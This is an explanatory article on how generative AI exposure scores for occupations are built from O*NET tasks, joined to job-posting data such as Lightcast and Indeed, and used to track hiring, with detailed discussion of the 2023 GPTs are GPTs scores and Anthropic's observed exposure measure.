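# Generative AI exposure scores for occupations and how they are used to track hiring

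## How an exposure score is joined to job postings

A generative AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a large language model (text-trained software that can write, summarise and program on request) could speed up or take over, or how much of that work people already give to one. Economists have built many such scores since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and often use them to study whether employers now want fewer people for exposed work.

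Job postings, the online advertisements for vacancies, are a natural source for tracking hiring because they appear daily and nearly always carry a job title. Researchers match each title to an occupation code, then use the code to look up an exposure score. The rest is mostly arithmetic. None of these steps is hard, but each involves choices, and a reader who doesn't know those choices can easily misread a falling line on a chart.

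### From tasks to a score

Economists view a job as a bundle of tasks. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Dodini and Smith, gives the example of a medical records technician, who compiles patients' records, codes the data using standard classifications, and reviews the records for completeness. A language model may be good at one of these tasks and useless at another, so most scores start with ratings of individual tasks, which are then combined into a score for the occupation.

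In the United States the list of tasks usually comes from O\*NET, a free database that the Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with full data. The current file, O\*NET's *Task Statements*, holds 18,838 short descriptions of tasks, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. A rater, human or machine, gives every task a value. The best-known rubric, from 2023, turns on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes at equal quality. The occupation's score is then a weighted average:

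exposure score = sum over tasks of (task weight × task exposure), with weights that add up to 1.

The choice of task weights can change an occupation's exposure score. O\*NET calls a task "core" if at least 67 percent of the workers surveyed find it relevant to their job and its mean importance is at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. All other tasks are "supplemental". O\*NET's *Task Ratings* also gives figures for importance, relevance and frequency in 911 occupations, and a researcher can build weights from any of them. For example, if a clerk has four tasks and a model can do two of them, equal weights give a score of 0.5. If the two exposed tasks are core, the other two are supplemental, and core tasks count double, the same job scores 4/6, or 0.67.

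The task lists also become outdated. O\*NET publishes a new release every quarter, but each occupation is updated only every few years. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) puts the survey cycle at five years. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) found an average of only 71 observations per occupation, and the oldest profiles in the O\*NET version it used dated from 2006. A score built on O\*NET therefore reflects how a few dozen workers described the job at some earlier date, and it doesn't change if employers have since rewritten the job around AI.

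### From a score to an occupation code

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) links exposure scores to job postings. Federal agencies must use it when they publish statistics on occupations. According to *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations, grouped into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. Each code has six digits, and digits further to the right identify narrower groups. For example, 19-0000 covers life, physical and social scientists, 19-1000 life scientists, 19-1010 agricultural and food scientists, and 19-1011 animal scientists.

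Here, a job is the work one person does at one workplace, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. A job titled "coronary care unit staff nurse" belongs to the occupation "registered nurses" (code 29-1141) and gets the same score as every other job in it.

Exposure scores and job postings are harder to join when their occupation codes differ in detail. O\*NET adds a level below the six-digit SOC code (a barista is 35-3023.01), so a researcher whose postings carry only six-digit codes has to average the finer scores first. Matching on only the first two digits would give software developers and statisticians the same score. The codes also change between editions of the SOC. A revision is due in 2028, and moving scores from the old codes to the new ones requires a crosswalk, a table that matches codes between two classifications. If an old occupation splits into two, both new ones get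 the old score unless someone rates their tasks again.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

A high exposure score means that a model could do a good part of an occupation's work or, in some versions of the score, already does. It does not imply that the firms employing these workers use the model (adoption) or that they then hire fewer people (displacement).

A fixed exposure score does not change as more firms adopt AI. Dodini and Smith note that two-thirds of firms in the Dallas Fed's survey of Texas businesses reported using AI in May 2026, up from 40 percent two years earlier. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post by Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that significantly more firms in the bank's district retrain workers in exposed occupations than cut hiring for them. Audoly,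 Guerin and Topa also point out that one hard-to-automate task can limit how far firms automate a whole occupation, even if models can do most of the other tasks. And when a service gets cheaper to produce, customers may buy more of it, which can raise hiring.

Some researchers split the score to try to measure displacement more closely. Goldman Sachs separated AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them, while the New York Fed used a single measure. Their analyses were published the same day and reached different conclusions, which Fortune (2026) attributed to this difference in method. Fortune's explanation slightly overstates the contrast, since the New York Fed's measure gives more weight to tasks that people hand over to AI entirely. But a single score per occupation still combines work that AI may take away with work that AI may make more valuable.

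### What a count of postings measures

The official US figure for job vacancies comes from the BLS *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (JOLTS). JOLTS breaks its estimates down by region, industry group, and public or private ownership, but not by occupation, so occupational exposure scores cannot be joined to them directly. This is the main reason researchers use data from companies that collect online job ads.

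Economists most often use job ads collected by Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass. The company gathers ads from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how programs copy new ads from these sites and how Lightcast removes duplicates. The same vacancy often appears in many places, so Lightcast treats ads with matching fields, such as title, company and location, as one posting if they appear within 60 days of each other. This removes up to 80 percent of the ads it collects. A job advertised on different sites every day for a year would still be counted six times.

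Software then assigns each ad an occupation, applying hand-written rules first and using a machine-learning model for ads that no rule fits. Meisenbacher and colleagues cite a 2019 University of Virginia review that put the accuracy of the occupation, education and experience fields below 80 percent and found that 29 percent of the ads in a regional sample were duplicates even after cleaning. Coding has very likely improved since then, but a developer ad misclassified as a clerk ad still gets the wrong exposure score. If such errors are random, they tend to make any real difference between exposed and unexposed work look smaller.

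Lightcast also recodes its entire history of postings every four weeks with its latest software, so two researchers who download the 2022 postings in different months may get different numbers. Lightcast's *Investment Support* advises clients who need a stable record to save their own monthly copies.

Lightcast offers two counts of job ads. "Newly posted" covers ads that first appeared in a given month, which is a flow. "Active" covers every ad that was live during the month, including older ones, which is closer to a stock. The active count can rise while the number of new ads stays the same. If employers post 100 new ads a month and each stays up for one month, about 100 are live at any time. If each stays up for two months, about 200 are live, even though employers have not decided to hire anyone extra. The active count also depends on when Lightcast treats an old ad as expired. Its documentation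 has given both 61 days and 120 days as the limit, and the company acknowledges that better expiry methods can shift historical trend lines for active postings.

Lightcast's total number of job postings is close to official vacancy counts. The company's own comparison with JOLTS puts its coverage since 2013 at 99.1 percent on average. The mix of occupations matches less well. For the OECD, Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues (2024) compared Lightcast with official vacancy data in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, reports a considerably better match across regions than across occupations or industries. This is a problem for exposure studies because they rely on differences between occupations. The supporting material to *Complement or substitute?* (2024) says the data lean towards professional and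 technical jobs, while Dodini and Smith list farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services among the jobs that Lightcast under-represents. Much of this under-represented work is manual, and manual work tends to have low exposure scores.

Online postings overrepresent office jobs, so they make the economy look more exposed than it is. This would not distort trends if the bias stayed constant. But if builders start to advertise online, the share of every office occupation falls even when demand for office staff has not changed. The Chinese collection behind *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) is an extreme case. It grew from 30 million ads in 2022 to 287 million in 2025. Some of that growth is real and some comes from wider coverage of the job platforms, and its authors could not fully separate the two. For comparisons over time, they use shares within each platform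 or only platforms with stable coverage, never raw counts.

A posting is an employer's advertisement, and one ad may represent several vacancies or none. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) attributes "ghost jobs", ads that the employer does not mean to fill, largely to the very low cost of posting an additional ad. It is hard to establish how common they are because outsiders cannot easily verify an employer's intentions. Even a genuine vacancy is not yet a hire, and the official survey counts the two differently. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the survey counts openings on the last business day of the month and hires over the whole month. An opening disappears when a candidate accepts an offer, but the hire counts only once the person starts work.

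Another common source is the job site Indeed, which publishes an index instead of a count. *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, describes the index as a seasonally adjusted seven-day average measured against 1 February 2020. Indeed adjusts each occupational sector separately. The index is good for following one sector over time, but it can't be used to calculate that sector's share of all postings without the underlying counts.

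### Exposed postings and postings that mention AI

Studies report both the share of postings in exposed occupations and the share of postings that mention AI, which are easy to confuse but measure different things. An ad for a copywriter counts toward the first share even if it never mentions AI. An ad for a laboratory scientist who can use ChatGPT counts toward the second, whatever the occupation's exposure score.

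The second share has been rising fast. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, put it at 4.2 percent of American postings at the end of 2025 and at nearly 5 percent two months later (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The share can rise while hiring falls. On the Australian site SEEK, ads that mention AI skills grew by 72.6 percent in the year to October 2026 while the total number of ads fell by 6.4 percent, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*.

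The figure also doesn't track generative AI alone. Indeed's share peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, because of demand for older machine-learning skills. It then dropped and started to climb again in mid-2023. Definitions vary too. The series in Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* includes any ad that lists at least one skill from a Lightcast list, which includes AI ethics and governance. A mention of AI may not mean much, since roughly a quarter of the ads whose wording Indeed Hiring Lab examined gave little context for how the worker would use AI.

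In September 2024 Indeed Hiring Lab compared sectors by the share of their skills that generative AI was likely to replace and by the share of their job ads that mentioned it. The two measures were loosely related, with a correlation of 0.52 in the United States. Insurance had a high share of skills that AI was likely to replace, but almost none of its ads mentioned the technology. Indeed's economists suggested regulation, cultural unease and a lack of infrastructure as possible reasons, and added that workers may well use the tools in jobs whose ads don't mention them.

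### Three ways to combine score and postings

Once every posting has a score, researchers summarise the scores using one of three methods. An invented labour market with three occupations shows how the methods differ.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Postings before | Postings after | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 0.8 | 300 | 300 | 30% | 24% |
| Clerks | 0.5 | 300 | 375 | 30% | 30% |
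| Labourers | 0.1 | 400 | 575 | 40% | 46% |
| All | | 1,000 | 1,250 | 100% | 100% |

**Mean exposure** is the sum of each occupation's share of postings multiplied by its score. It falls by about a tenth, from 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.43 before to 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.388 afterwards. If each occupation's score stays fixed, the mean can change only when the mix of postings changes. Wang and colleagues score every ad separately, so they can split a change in the mean into the part due to a different mix of postings and the part due to changes in the jobs themselves.

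Another way to track hiring is to set a cutoff score for the most exposed group and follow the postings above it, either as a share of all postings or as a count. If only the developers are above the cutoff, the exposed share falls from 30 to 24 percent while the count stays at 300. A cutoff of 0.2 also includes the clerks, and the share falls from 60 to 54 percent while the count rises from 600 to 675. A headline writer could correctly report either "AI-exposed jobs lose ground" or "AI-exposed jobs grow by an eighth" from the same table.

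In the example, employers advertised for as many developers as before, so there is no sign that demand for developers fell. Their share fell because employers wanted many more labourers, perhaps because of a building boom. A share measures an occupation against all the others, so it can change when postings for any of them change. It can also hide a real collapse. If all three occupations lost half their postings, mean exposure would stay at exactly 0.43, even though 150 developer postings had disappeared. But shares cancel out changes that affect all postings equally, such as a data company adding a large job board. Counts show an overall collapse but are distorted by changes like the added job board, so it is useful to have both.

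**The event study.** This is a regression that follows the gap between more and less exposed occupations, period by period, around an event. The event is usually the release of ChatGPT. In simplified form:

log of postings = a constant for each occupation + a constant for each quarter + the exposure gap in that quarter + error.

A constant for each occupation accounts for some occupations always advertising more than others, and a constant for each period accounts for changes in the whole economy. Researchers then estimate the remaining gap in postings between more and less exposed occupations, setting it to zero in a reference period just before the event being studied. Liberty Street Economics uses the third quarter of 2022 as its reference period, counts an occupation as exposed if its score is at least 0.2, and gives more weight to occupations that had more vacancies in 2019. Dodini and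 Smith use no cutoff. They estimate how postings differ for every 10 percentage points of automatable tasks, and they compare occupations only within the same industry so that a slump across the technology industry is not mistaken for an effect of AI.

This method is based on difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. In the example, developer postings stayed at 300, while postings for the other two occupations together grew from 700 to 950, or 36 percent. If developer postings had grown at the same rate, there would have been 407, so the actual number was 26 percent lower. This method therefore also produces a large relative fall for an occupation whose postings did not drop.

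Attributing those 26 percent to AI depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the two groups would have moved in step without the event. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they look at the years before. If the gap was already widening then (a pre-trend), the same cause may have continued to widen it afterward. A stable gap before the event supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since something else may have affected exposed occupations at about the same time. Interest rates are the most commonly suggested alternative. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that highly exposed occupations cluster in information, finance and professional services, where hiring is sensitive to interest rates.

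The comparison group can also cause problems, because AI may affect it too. Suppose a new tool leads employers to replace 50 developer ads with 50 ads for clerks who can use it. Developers lose 50 postings and clerks gain 50, so the gap between them widens by 100, though the total number of postings has not changed.

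## The 2023 GPTs are GPTs scores

Much of the research on generative AI and hiring builds on one set of exposure scores. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated which tasks in O\*NET a language model could speed up. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania.

The title "GPTs are GPTs" plays on two meanings of GPT. One is "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The other, used by economists, is "general-purpose technology", an invention like the steam engine that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. "GPTs are GPTs" examines whether language models are a general-purpose technology, and for that the scores only need to get the average level of exposure about right. A study of hiring compares occupations with each other,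 so it also needs the scores to put them in roughly the right order.

### The rubric

Eloundou and colleagues started from an O\*NET release that lists 19,265 tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities". These activities, such as "Study scripts to determine project requirements", are more general than tasks and can recur across occupations. A task can have several activities attached to it, or none.

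For each task or activity, a rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the usual software and the most powerful language model OpenAI had at the time. Under the rubric, the model takes in text and produces text, handles at most 2,000 words of context, and has no information from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The rater then assigns the task or activity to one of four classes.

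| Class | When it applies | Example from the rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing products after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, can halve the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2, latent exposure | The model alone may not halve the time, but software built on it could | Prescribing medication such as antihistamines |
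| E3, image-based exposure | The model saves significant time once it comes with a system that can view, caption and create images | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 into E2 in all their analyses, so in practice there are three classes.

"Equal quality" means that a third party, usually whoever receives the work, would not notice or care that a model had helped. The authors call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and they set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. In their own trial labelling, applying the threshold came close to judging whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. A tool that saves 40 percent of the time on every task in an occupation therefore leaves that occupation's score at zero.

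The rubric's classes measure what a language model adds to the tools a worker already has, not how difficult a task is. For example, creating new technology, a task of computer research scientists, is E1, while booking a table at a restaurant is only E2. The explanation given to raters is that booking apps already exist, so a language model alone adds nothing, though someone could build a tool that uses the app on request.

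### Human raters and GPT-4

The authors labelled the activities that clearly need physical effort or manual skill. Contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks. The authors then combined the activity labels into task scores, and the task scores into occupation scores.

The second rater was an early version of GPT-4, which labelled every task and was given the occupation each one belonged to. The human raters mostly saw an activity without knowing which occupations it belonged to. The team also adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels, so agreement between GPT-4 and the humans is not a fully independent check on either.

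### Alpha, beta and zeta

Three scores follow from the labels, and they differ only in how much credit they give to E2:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the weighted shares of an occupation's tasks in each class. Alpha is meant as a lower bound on exposure and zeta (written as gamma in some later papers) as an upper bound. Beta gives E2 half credit because firms need to make extra investments before they can use software built on the model.

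Suppose an occupation has two core tasks, one E1 and one E2, and two supplemental tasks, one E0 and one E1. Core tasks count double, so the weights are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 6:

- alpha = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 3/6 = 0.50
- beta = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 4/6 = 0.67
- zeta = (2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 5/6 = 0.83

With equal weights, beta would be 0.63. Eloundou and colleagues use double weights for some results and equal weights for others, and report that the choice makes little difference.

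Suppose each of the four tasks takes a quarter of the week and the model exactly halves the time for every exposed task. The worker then saves a quarter of the week on the two E1 tasks, and another eighth if somebody builds the software for the E2 task. Even with that software, the total saving is 37.5 percent of the week and the worker still has to work on all four tasks, so a beta of 0.67 doesn't mean that AI can do two-thirds of the job.

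Quite different jobs can also have the same beta. An occupation's beta is 0.5 if all its tasks are E2, or if half are E1 and half are E0. In the first case, the time savings depend on someone building the right software, while in the second, workers could save time on half their tasks as soon as they had access to ChatGPT. Researchers who use only beta in a hiring study would expect the same effect in both jobs.

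### Results

On the beta score, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed, and about 19 percent in occupations with at least half. These two figures became the best-known results. The averages across occupations were:

| Score | Human ratings | GPT-4 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Zeta | 0.46 | 0.55 |

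E2 tasks account for more than half of the average beta, even though they count for only half as much as E1 tasks. By the human ratings, only 3 percent of workers had over half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, compared with up to 49 percent with additional software counted in full. The 2024 version in *Science*, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, gives similar figures of roughly 1.8 percent of jobs with simple interfaces and just over 46 percent with current and likely future software.

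Exposure tended to rise with pay and with the preparation a job requires, which O\*NET divides into five levels. The average human-rated beta was 0.06 at the lowest level, 0.47 at the fourth, where workers typically need a bachelor's degree, and 0.43 at the highest. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no tasks that any rater considered exposed. Survey researchers, writers and translators were near the top of the human ranking. A comparison of high-beta and low-beta occupations is therefore also largely a comparison of well-paid office work and manual work.

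### How well the raters agreed

Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the human labels and with those GPT-4 gave under slightly different instructions. In the table, "agreement" is how often two sets of labels match. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Score | Agreement, humans and GPT-4 | Correlation, humans and GPT-4 | Agreement, GPT-4 with two prompts | Correlation, GPT-4 with two prompts |
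| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | 80.8% | 0.223 | 91.1% | 0.611 |
| Beta | 65.6% | 0.591 | 76.0% | 0.705 |
| Zeta | 82.1% | 0.654 | 82.4% | 0.680 |

Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8 percent of tasks for alpha, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.223. Two raters who each put one task in seven into E1 at random would still agree on about 75 percent of tasks, because both would answer "not E1" most of the time. Humans and GPT-4 rated almost the same share of tasks as directly exposed (E1), roughly one in seven, but they mostly chose different tasks. The published percentages imply that both chose E1 for only about 5 percent of all tasks, or about a third of the tasks that each of them put there.

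Agreement is lowest for beta, but it is also harder to reach because raters must choose the same one of three classes. They agreed 65.6 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent expected from random labels with the same class sizes. Agreement is highest for zeta, which only measures whether a task has any exposure.

Most users of the scores work with occupations, and at that level "GPTs are GPTs" reports high agreement between the human and GPT-4 ratings on beta. This makes sense, because random errors in rating individual tasks partly cancel out when the tasks are averaged. Consistent differences between the raters do not cancel out, and they show up in alpha. For occupations that typically require a master's degree, the average alpha was 0.26 from the human ratings and 0.14 from GPT-4's. For those that require some college but no degree, GPT-4's average was higher, at 0.34 compared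 with 0.23 from humans. A researcher studying whether AI is hurting demand for highly educated workers could get different answers depending on whose alpha they use.

On zeta, humans rated 15 occupations as fully exposed, compared with 86 for GPT-4. GPT-4 gave mathematicians an alpha of 100 percent, while humans gave no occupation an alpha above 76.5 percent. GPT-4's ratings also changed with the wording of its instructions. Its average beta across 750 occupations was 0.33 with the first version and 0.26 with the second.

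"GPTs are GPTs" doesn't examine the causes of disagreement closely, but it describes a few kinds of task that both raters tended to have trouble scoring. In meetings and negotiations, several people would have to change their habits before the model could save any time. In counselling, rules or norms call for a human. For some tasks, such as making reservations, other software already does the job.

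Eloundou and colleagues treat neither the human ratings nor GPT-4's ratings as the truth, but they present the human ratings as their main results. Later researchers have often preferred the GPT-4 ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, uses the GPT-4-rated beta as its main language-model measure and leaves the human ratings out of its comparisons.

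### Raters who don't do the jobs

The raters were not required to know the occupations they judged. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their annotators knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that good labels would require people who do the work or know it in depth.

"GPTs are GPTs" gives an example of how rating an activity without its occupation can go wrong. Online merchants and gambling cage workers, who are casino cashiers, share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions". The cage worker cashes cheques and processes credit card advances for patrons in person, while the merchant e-mails customers to confirm that an order has gone through. A language model can help more with the merchant's task, but a rater who sees only the activity has to give both the same label. The team collected extra labels where disagreement was large, which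 should have caught some of these cases. GPT-4 saw the task and the occupation together, so its ratings avoid this problem, which is a decent argument for using them.

GPT-4 had no experience of the jobs it labeled either. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object that such labels reflect the assumptions built into one company's model rather than evidence about the work or about what current systems can do. In their experiments, more than 20 percent of the labels changed when they raised the sampling temperature alone, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1. They used newer models, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to GPT-4. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin, Vu and Persico, who call it circular to use the technology under study to measure its own reach.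 Their paper, *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), reports that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across three newer models given the same tasks.

Raters also have to estimate the time saved without seeing anyone do the task. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares ratings from a rubric with ratings based on simulated interactions between a worker and a model. With the rubric, 68.7 percent of occupations had at least half of their tasks at medium or high exposure, compared with 46.6 percent with the simulation. This suggests that people and models may be too generous when they judge a task from a one-line description. It doesn't show how far off the 2023 scores are, because the rubric was a later one and the workers were simulated.

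Beta seems much better at separating desk work from physical work than at ranking different kinds of desk work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) builds a new exposure measure that has a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with beta. The correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when a check screens out physical tasks. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the range of scores narrows. Still, two measures can agree closely on how accountants compare with roofers but much less on how accountants compare with lawyers. Hiring studies that try to rule out other explanations often compare similar occupations, where beta's rankings are least certain.

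### Credit for software that nobody had built

The rubric labels a task E2 if it is "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time the task takes. In early 2023, software that met this condition included tools to summarise documents of more than 2,000 words, look up recent facts on the internet, search a company's own files or mark student essays against a teacher's grading criteria.

A rater can decide whether such software is imaginable, but no measurement supports the 0.5 weight, which gives it half the credit of a tool that already exists. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) call this weight a choice that no data can settle, and calculate that moving it from 0 to 1 raises the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. A weight of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise for a rough picture of the whole economy.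 It is harder to defend in a study of monthly job postings, because a task that depends on future software shouldn't affect hiring until that software is available, unless employers cut back in anticipation.

The line between E1 and E2 has also moved. Current chatbots can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs, so Mouchel and colleagues count these abilities as direct exposure in their updated rubric. Some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do, but the published beta still counts them as half. Other E2 tasks face obstacles that a better model doesn't remove, such as negotiating contracts, the rubric's example, where many people would first have to agree to use the new tools. The 2023 labels don't separate these two kinds of task, so a researcher can't tell from beta which occupations have tasks that have become directly exposed since then.

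### A job as a list of tasks

All three scores assume that an occupation is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues write that it is unclear how far occupations break down into tasks, and that a list may leave out skills people need but rarely state. They say their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown doesn't represent how most work gets done.

"GPTs are GPTs" gives barbers as an example of a strange result. Their exposure score is reasonably high, which the paper attributes to not weighting tasks by their importance to the occupation. A barber may have several small tasks that involve records or messages, and together these can count for as much as cutting hair. The paper reports one set of analyses using O\*NET's importance ratings, which did not significantly change the overall results. This is some reassurance about the averages, but not about the scores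 of individual occupations such as barbers. Mouchel and colleagues prefer to weight tasks by their share of working time, which they estimate from O\*NET's surveys of workers. This would correct the barbers' score, at least if the survey answers are accurate.

Better weights don't help if the value of one task depends on how well someone does another. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the aleximas Substack, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat, whom nobody wants to hire. Economists call such tasks complements and often describe them with Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others.

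Suppose a job has two tasks, and its output is the quality of the first multiplied by the quality of the second. The worker has one hour, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Half an hour on each gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a model takes over the first task at the same quality of 0.5, the worker can spend the full hour on the second, and output rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The job's beta is 0.5 because the model alone can do one of its two equally weighted tasks. The worker now produces twice as much, and an employer might well want to hire more such workers, even though the score seems to suggest that half the job is gone.

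Gans and Goldfarb (2026) develop this idea in *O-Ring Automation* and conclude that indices which add up task exposure linearly overstate displacement when tasks are complements. The important factors in their model are which tasks remain as bottlenecks and how workers shift their time towards them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, Gans applies the same reasoning to managers who spend less time on scheduling. This is theory, and its practical importance depends on how strongly tasks depend on each other in real jobs, which O\*NET doesn't record.

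The order of tasks can matter as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes AI taking over chains of neighbouring steps. Two jobs might each have eight steps, four of them exposed. In the first job, the exposed steps follow each other, so a worker can hand the whole block to AI and check the result once. In the second, they alternate with steps that only a person can do, so the worker has to hand over and check four times. Both jobs have the same score, but the first is much easier to automate. The paper provides some evidence for this, finding that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it.

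Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, add that employers pay for jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI also depends on how much it costs to separate the exposed tasks from the rest. If separating them is expensive, a person may keep the whole job even when a model could do much of it.

These arguments make beta hard to refute with hiring data, because a high score can be compatible with postings falling, staying flat or even rising.

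### How the scores became the default

The scores were early, covered nearly the whole American economy, and were available for individual tasks as well as occupations. Researchers with job postings or payroll records could match the scores to their data by occupation code, without rating anything themselves. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Cohere's research lab, calls them a central empirical input to the debate about the future of work. According to Cohere (2026), the IMF and the OECD have cited the 80 and 19 percent figures, and proposals in the US Senate have referred to them.

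Lund and colleagues describe several uses of the scores. Humlum and Vestergaard used them to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbots in Danish workplaces, but could include only occupations that matched cleanly between the American and international classifications. Serôdio used them as one of four exposure measures for the United Kingdom. Klein Teeselink and Carey joined beta to hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries and found a 6.1 percent decline in highly exposed occupations. They also found that automation predicted wage stagnation and job loss only when it lowered the expertise a job requires, and beta cannot distinguish this kind of automation from others. Anthropic uses the 2023 labels as a filter in its own score, which otherwise relies on records of actual use.

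Once many studies use the same score, researchers have good reason to keep using it, because a new measure makes results harder to compare. Mouchel and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that the 2023 scores are still used because nobody designed the measurement to be repeated. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET has added and dropped tasks since the 2023 labels were made, so the labels describe an older task list.

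Eloundou and colleagues stated most of these limits themselves. They did not predict how fast language models would develop or how soon firms would adopt them. Their definition of exposure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they noted that even the highest-ranked occupations are not necessarily fully automatable. They also warned that social, economic and regulatory conditions would affect actual outcomes, and that results for the United States might not apply elsewhere.

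Lund and colleagues mainly complain that these warnings often get lost when others use the scores. A 2026 Brookings Institution analysis of career pathways, by Heck and colleagues, draws on the scores only through two later studies. Its readers would have to trace the scores back through those studies to their source to learn that the original raters assumed a model that could handle 2,000 words.

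## Anthropic's observed exposure

The raters behind the 2023 scores judged what a language model could do. In March 2026, two Anthropic researchers built a new score that also uses records of what people ask the company's Claude models to do. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, call it observed exposure. A task adds to an occupation's score only if the 2023 raters considered it feasible and people already use Claude for it at work. It adds more if Claude does the task than if Claude only helps.

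### From conversations to tasks

The usage records come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a million conversations from individual accounts on Claude.ai in December 2024 and January 2025, leaving out business customers. Claude matched each conversation to the closest O\*NET task, working down a tree from broad groups of tasks to single ones. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

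About 36 percent of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11 percent in at least half, and 4 percent in at least three-quarters. Physical therapists showed use in 25 percent of their tasks, with conversations about research and patient education but none about hands-on treatment. Handa and colleagues also found use in at least a tenth of tasks in 57 percent of occupations, and compared this with the 2023 estimate of 80 percent. The comparison is loose because the 2023 estimate is a share of workers, not occupations.

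The Index also distinguishes automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the whole task or only passes error messages back to Claude until the result works. It counts as augmentation if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check finished work. In the first report, 43 percent of conversations were automation and 57 percent augmentation. The labels cover only what happens in the chat, so someone who asks for a complete e-mail and then rewrites half of it elsewhere still counts as automating. Handa and colleagues therefore think the true share of augmentation may be higher.

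### The formula

Massenkoff and McCrory use Index data from August and November 2025. They combine work-related conversations on Claude.ai with traffic through Anthropic's API, the interface that firms use to build Claude into their own software. The formula, as Mouchel and colleagues and Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, set it out, is:

task coverage = automation factor, if the task has at least 100 work-related observations and a 2023 beta of at least 0.5; otherwise 0

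automation factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of the task's use

observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × task coverage)

A hundred observations are about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, or one in 40,000. The shares of working time are Claude's own estimates. An invented job shows how the parts fit together:

| Task | Share of time | Use of Claude | Task coverage | Contribution |
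| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing routine reports | 40% | Fully automated | 1 | 0.40 |
| Planning projects | 20% | Augmentation only | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Visiting clients | 40% | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |
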